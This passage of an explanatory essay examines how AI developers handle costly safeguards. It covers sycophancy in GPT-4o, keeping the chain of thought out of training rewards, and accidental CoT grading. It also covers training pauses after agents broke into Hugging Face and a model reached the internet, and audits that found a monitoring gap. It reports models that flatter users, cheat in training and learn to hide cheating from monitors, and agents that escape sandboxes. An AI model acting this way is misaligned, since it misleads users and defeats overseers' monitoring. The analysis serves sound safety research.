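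OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes further work on this after the launch, an update of 3 October that reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65–80% and was made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. Outsiders still have little way to verify OpenAI's most important promise here, that experts' doubts can stop a launch even when the metrics look good.

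### Users who wanted the warmth back

OpenAI lost goodwill in April 2025 for releasing an update that flattered users too much. It lost goodwill again in August, when it replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend, and the backlash was so strong that the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. By then, Altman had announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again.

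On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red", which ranks above orange. According to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*, the priorities included personalization, speed and reliability, and OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) add in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Jacobs notes in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that Google's rival assistant Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

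OpenAI took users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). Users could choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, so this was not necessarily a retreat from reducing sycophancy. But users who pick the friendliest setting may also reward a model for agreeing with them.

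OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite petitions with more than 20,000 signatures. Some paying customers loved the model, but by then few of them were left. OpenAI publicly cited dwindling traffic, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

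In a memo to staff in late 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman replaced weekly active users with a measure of expected revenue as the company's main target, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. This could weaken the incentive to please free users who bring in little money. It could also give more influence to subscribers, for whom OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back.

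### Flattery in the models of 2026

Independent tests suggest that the improvement has lasted. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two of them, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The GPT-5.2 finding is more interesting because OpenAI developed that model partly in response to the demand for warmth.

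In OpenAI's own tests, which used long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

These tests mostly concern people in distress, so a model could do well on them and still overpraise someone's business plan. There is much less evidence on everyday flattery. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist ran five small tests on ChatGPT. When she said that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT agreed only in part, but when she said in a new conversation that social media had made them lonelier, its answer began "Broadly, yes." The difference could reflect the evidence about social media rather than flattery. It is also mild enough that few users would notice it, let alone complain.

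## What developers did with costly training safeguards in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began testing for sycophancy after ChatGPT's users complained about it. Customers can't complain about a missing safeguard they never knew about, so invisible safeguards are a better test of what companies do under commercial pressure. One such safeguard limits which parts of a model's output an AI judge can score, so it closely resembles protecting human feedback from manipulation.

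### Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Under its guidelines, automated graders (the AI judges and other programs that compute the reward) should not have access to the chain of thought, a reasoning model's written working, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI already had a policy against grading the chain of thought, but had sometimes broken that policy by accident.

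A developer who follows this rule gives up some useful training signals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists things a grader could reward if it saw the reasoning, such as brevity, valid steps, a particular style or the absence of offensive content. Rewarding valid steps could be valuable, since Li and colleagues found that a reward based only on the final answer also reinforces faulty steps that happen to reach the right answer. The developer also loses the most direct way to penalize a model that writes down a plan to cheat.

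OpenAI accepts these losses because it reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 training episodes and mentions the cheating in 90 of them. If the developer penalizes those 90, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by no longer mentioning it. Training might cut the cheating to 50 episodes and the mentions to zero, so anyone reading the reasoning would think the model had stopped cheating.

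OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives evidence that the reasoning is worth protecting. The company tested how well an AI monitor could predict a model's behaviour in 24 environments. In almost every setting, the monitor did much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. But it did very badly on a task designed to show whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible. Although this is only one task, the result suggests the rule may help least with flattery, which raters and users are especially likely to reward.

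The rule still lets a developer train a model to write clear answers, as in the prover-verifier experiments, if the judge sees only the answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning is riskier because, as OpenAI points out, it gives models an incentive to reason less, which could leave a monitor with less to read. This is another reason to apply a restricted output format only to the answer.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much the rule reduces performance. The loss can't be severe, because the company's reasoning models improved quickly while the policy was in place. OpenAI did study a related trade-off, which it calls the monitorability tax. A small model that reasons for a long time can perform almost as well as a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison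 only once, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. The company says it may become necessary to accept this trade-off as the stakes rise, but it does not commit to doing so.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic has a similar practice. In a December addition to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it was still not training on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly by autumn 2025 whether they did the same.

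Both companies that described the practice also failed to follow it in some training runs. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes three cases at Anthropic (CoT stands for chain of thought). In the first, the company exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning in training, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. The two later cases were technical errors, one of which affected three models before anyone noticed. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also had access to the reasoning. This affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

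The last column below shows the chance that a person would catch each error by inspecting what the grader saw in 100 randomly chosen episodes.

| Models | Share of training episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

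Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic could have noticed the largest error with a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Two weeks of work by an engineer who costs $1 million a year come to about $40,000. The post describes its estimates as wild speculation by people who don't work at Anthropic, but even if they are ten times too low, the cost would be trivial for a frontier developer.

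Nobody seems to have decided that the rule was too expensive. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A safeguard can fail this way whatever it costs. Redwood also notes that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its claims about risk, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

OpenAI found no clear sign that the accidental grading had made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed, and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the lapse would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had penalized it each time. That would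 be only 15 episodes in a million, too few to change the overall monitorability score, but training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal. (The review gives the share as 150 in a million, apparently a slip.)

Developers can also damage the reasoning without grading it. If they reward a model for how its answers sound, the model may carry the same habits into its reasoning. They may also train new models on text from older ones whose reasoning was already unreliable. For these reasons, Redwood Research thinks activists and company staff shouldn't concentrate too much on this one rule.

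### Policies that depend on rivals

Unlike the rule about graders, some broader safety policies depend on what other companies do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is that if a careful company pauses while a less careful one is close behind, the less careful one takes the lead and the world may be no safer. But this means the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

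Anthropic also changed a threshold for biological risk in version 3.3 of its safety policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the change made the threshold harder to reach. He called it another weakening of the policy and objected that the model's system card presented it as a clarification.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly conditional on other developers' actions. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

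These conditions make the clause narrower than a promise to match whatever rivals do. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the comparison with a rival can set a low minimum. If a rival's safeguards rate 4 on some scale and OpenAI's rate 10, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still satisfy the last condition. Only the other conditions, above all OpenAI's own assessment of overall risk, could rule this out.

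The framework also leaves out most of the ways human feedback could go wrong. Under it, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits and investigations cover how people use released models, not whether a model in training is learning to persuade its raters. The Model Spec does guide training, but its instruction against sycophancy didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic GPT-4o update later that month.

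OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that has learned to win approval with weak answers would do far less harm than that, so the policy gives OpenAI little reason to pay for better feedback unless bad feedback leads to much greater harm.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI accepted larger costs in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its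 AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that frontier models now train offline.

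OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, close to the 28 days that Gleave's rollback added to the example schedule with week-long training runs. OpenAI has therefore accepted a delay of about that size at least once, but it paused in response to specific incidents, while the rollback would delay every release.

Some of the new costs will last. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference computing it monitors, although the amount varies. If it monitored half of its inference computing, the total would rise by 10%, the level Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But his argument about customers doesn't apply to the August requirements, which covered training, evaluations and an unreleased model. Help Net Security also reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research.

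OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, it confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models like Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It said its new requirements, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, slow model releases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company withdrew a long-running model from internal use after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an employee who called the system well loved and said that taking it down had slowed the company's work.

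These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up time, computing and a planned release for safety, but weaker evidence that it would do the same to protect human feedback. When a model fools a rater, there may be no record that anything went wrong, whereas a break-in has victims who can investigate it and complain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

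### When a developer would adopt a safeguard alone

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5% of its revenue, and customers who bring in another 10% of revenue leave for rivals that don't use it. Adopting it alone costs the developer 15%, so the safeguard is worth adopting only if it prevents expected losses of more than 15% of revenue. If every developer has to adopt it, customers can't avoid it by switching, and it is worth adopting if it prevents expected losses of more than 5%.

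A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue might face a 4% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $50 billion. Its expected loss would be $2 billion a year, or 10% of revenue. If a safeguard removed the whole risk, adopting it alone would cost the developer $3 billion to save that $2 billion. If all developers were required to adopt it, the cost would fall to $1 billion for the same saving. The developer could therefore sincerely support the requirement while refusing to adopt the safeguard first.

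The table shows how the break-even point moves when the assumptions change.

| Situation | Expected loss the safeguard must prevent |
|---|---|
| One developer adopts it and customers worth 10% leave | 15% |
| One developer adopts it, but customers value it and only 4% leave | 9% |
| One developer adopts it and attracts customers worth 3% | 2% |
| Everyone must adopt it, and everyone complies | 5% |
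| Everyone must adopt it, but there is a 30% chance that rivals cheat | 8% |
| The same, with audits that cost 0.5% and cut the chance of cheating to 5% | 6% |

A safeguard's break-even point can rise or fall depending on what customers can see. A customer who can see that a coding model makes fewer hidden mistakes has a reason to stay, but one who notices only that a chatbot has become less warm may leave. Customers can't see how many raters judged each comparison, so hiring more raters would drive them away only if the expense raised prices or slowed improvement. They also can't reward the developer for hiring more unless someone they trust confirms that it did.

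Liability changes how much of the expected loss the developer bears. In the example, the developer pays for the whole $50 billion failure. If it paid only $20 billion and other people bore the rest, its expected loss would be 4% of revenue, and even a common requirement would cost it more than it saved. Full liability would raise its expected loss back to 10%, which would make the common requirement worthwhile for the developer but would not lead it to act alone. Courts may find liability hard to apply to human feedback, because someone would have to show that a flaw in training caused a particular harm.

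Audits make a common requirement more reliable, because a developer can gain an advantage by cheating. Suppose a developer secretly drops the safeguard while its rivals keep it. It saves 5% of revenue, gains customers worth 10% and takes on an expected loss of 10%, for a net gain of 5%. If auditors catch half of such violations, the fine has to be more than 10% of revenue to make cheating unprofitable.

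### What outside auditors can see

Outside audits of training safeguards have just begun. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

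In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside assessors. Apollo's work is the most relevant to feedback. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether a model's misbehaviour would be detectable. Among other claims, Apollo will examine whether training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards.

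OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Altman pledged in September, when he promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies also fear that assessors could take secrets to rivals, a risk that isn't in the table.

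### No common requirement for feedback safeguards

No published company policy, law or accord appears to require capped optimization, a restricted output format or several raters per item. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It describes the risks it covers as catastrophic under the Californian law and systemic under the European one. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

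The White House Accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside auditors. But it is voluntary and doesn't appear to say how developers should collect or use human judgements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in an essay on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The rule about graders is only a guideline that OpenAI wrote, although others could adopt it.

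A requirement could also mandate the wrong safeguard. A compulsory KL penalty could hold back training on maths, where an automatic check gives a reliable reward, and requiring three raters per comparison could use money better spent on more comparisons.

A more flexible rule would require developers to disclose what their graders can see, how they limit optimization and how many raters judge each comparison. Auditors could check these disclosures against training records and a sample of grader inputs. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing weak safeguards, but it would let customers and regulators compare companies' safeguards, which they currently can't see.
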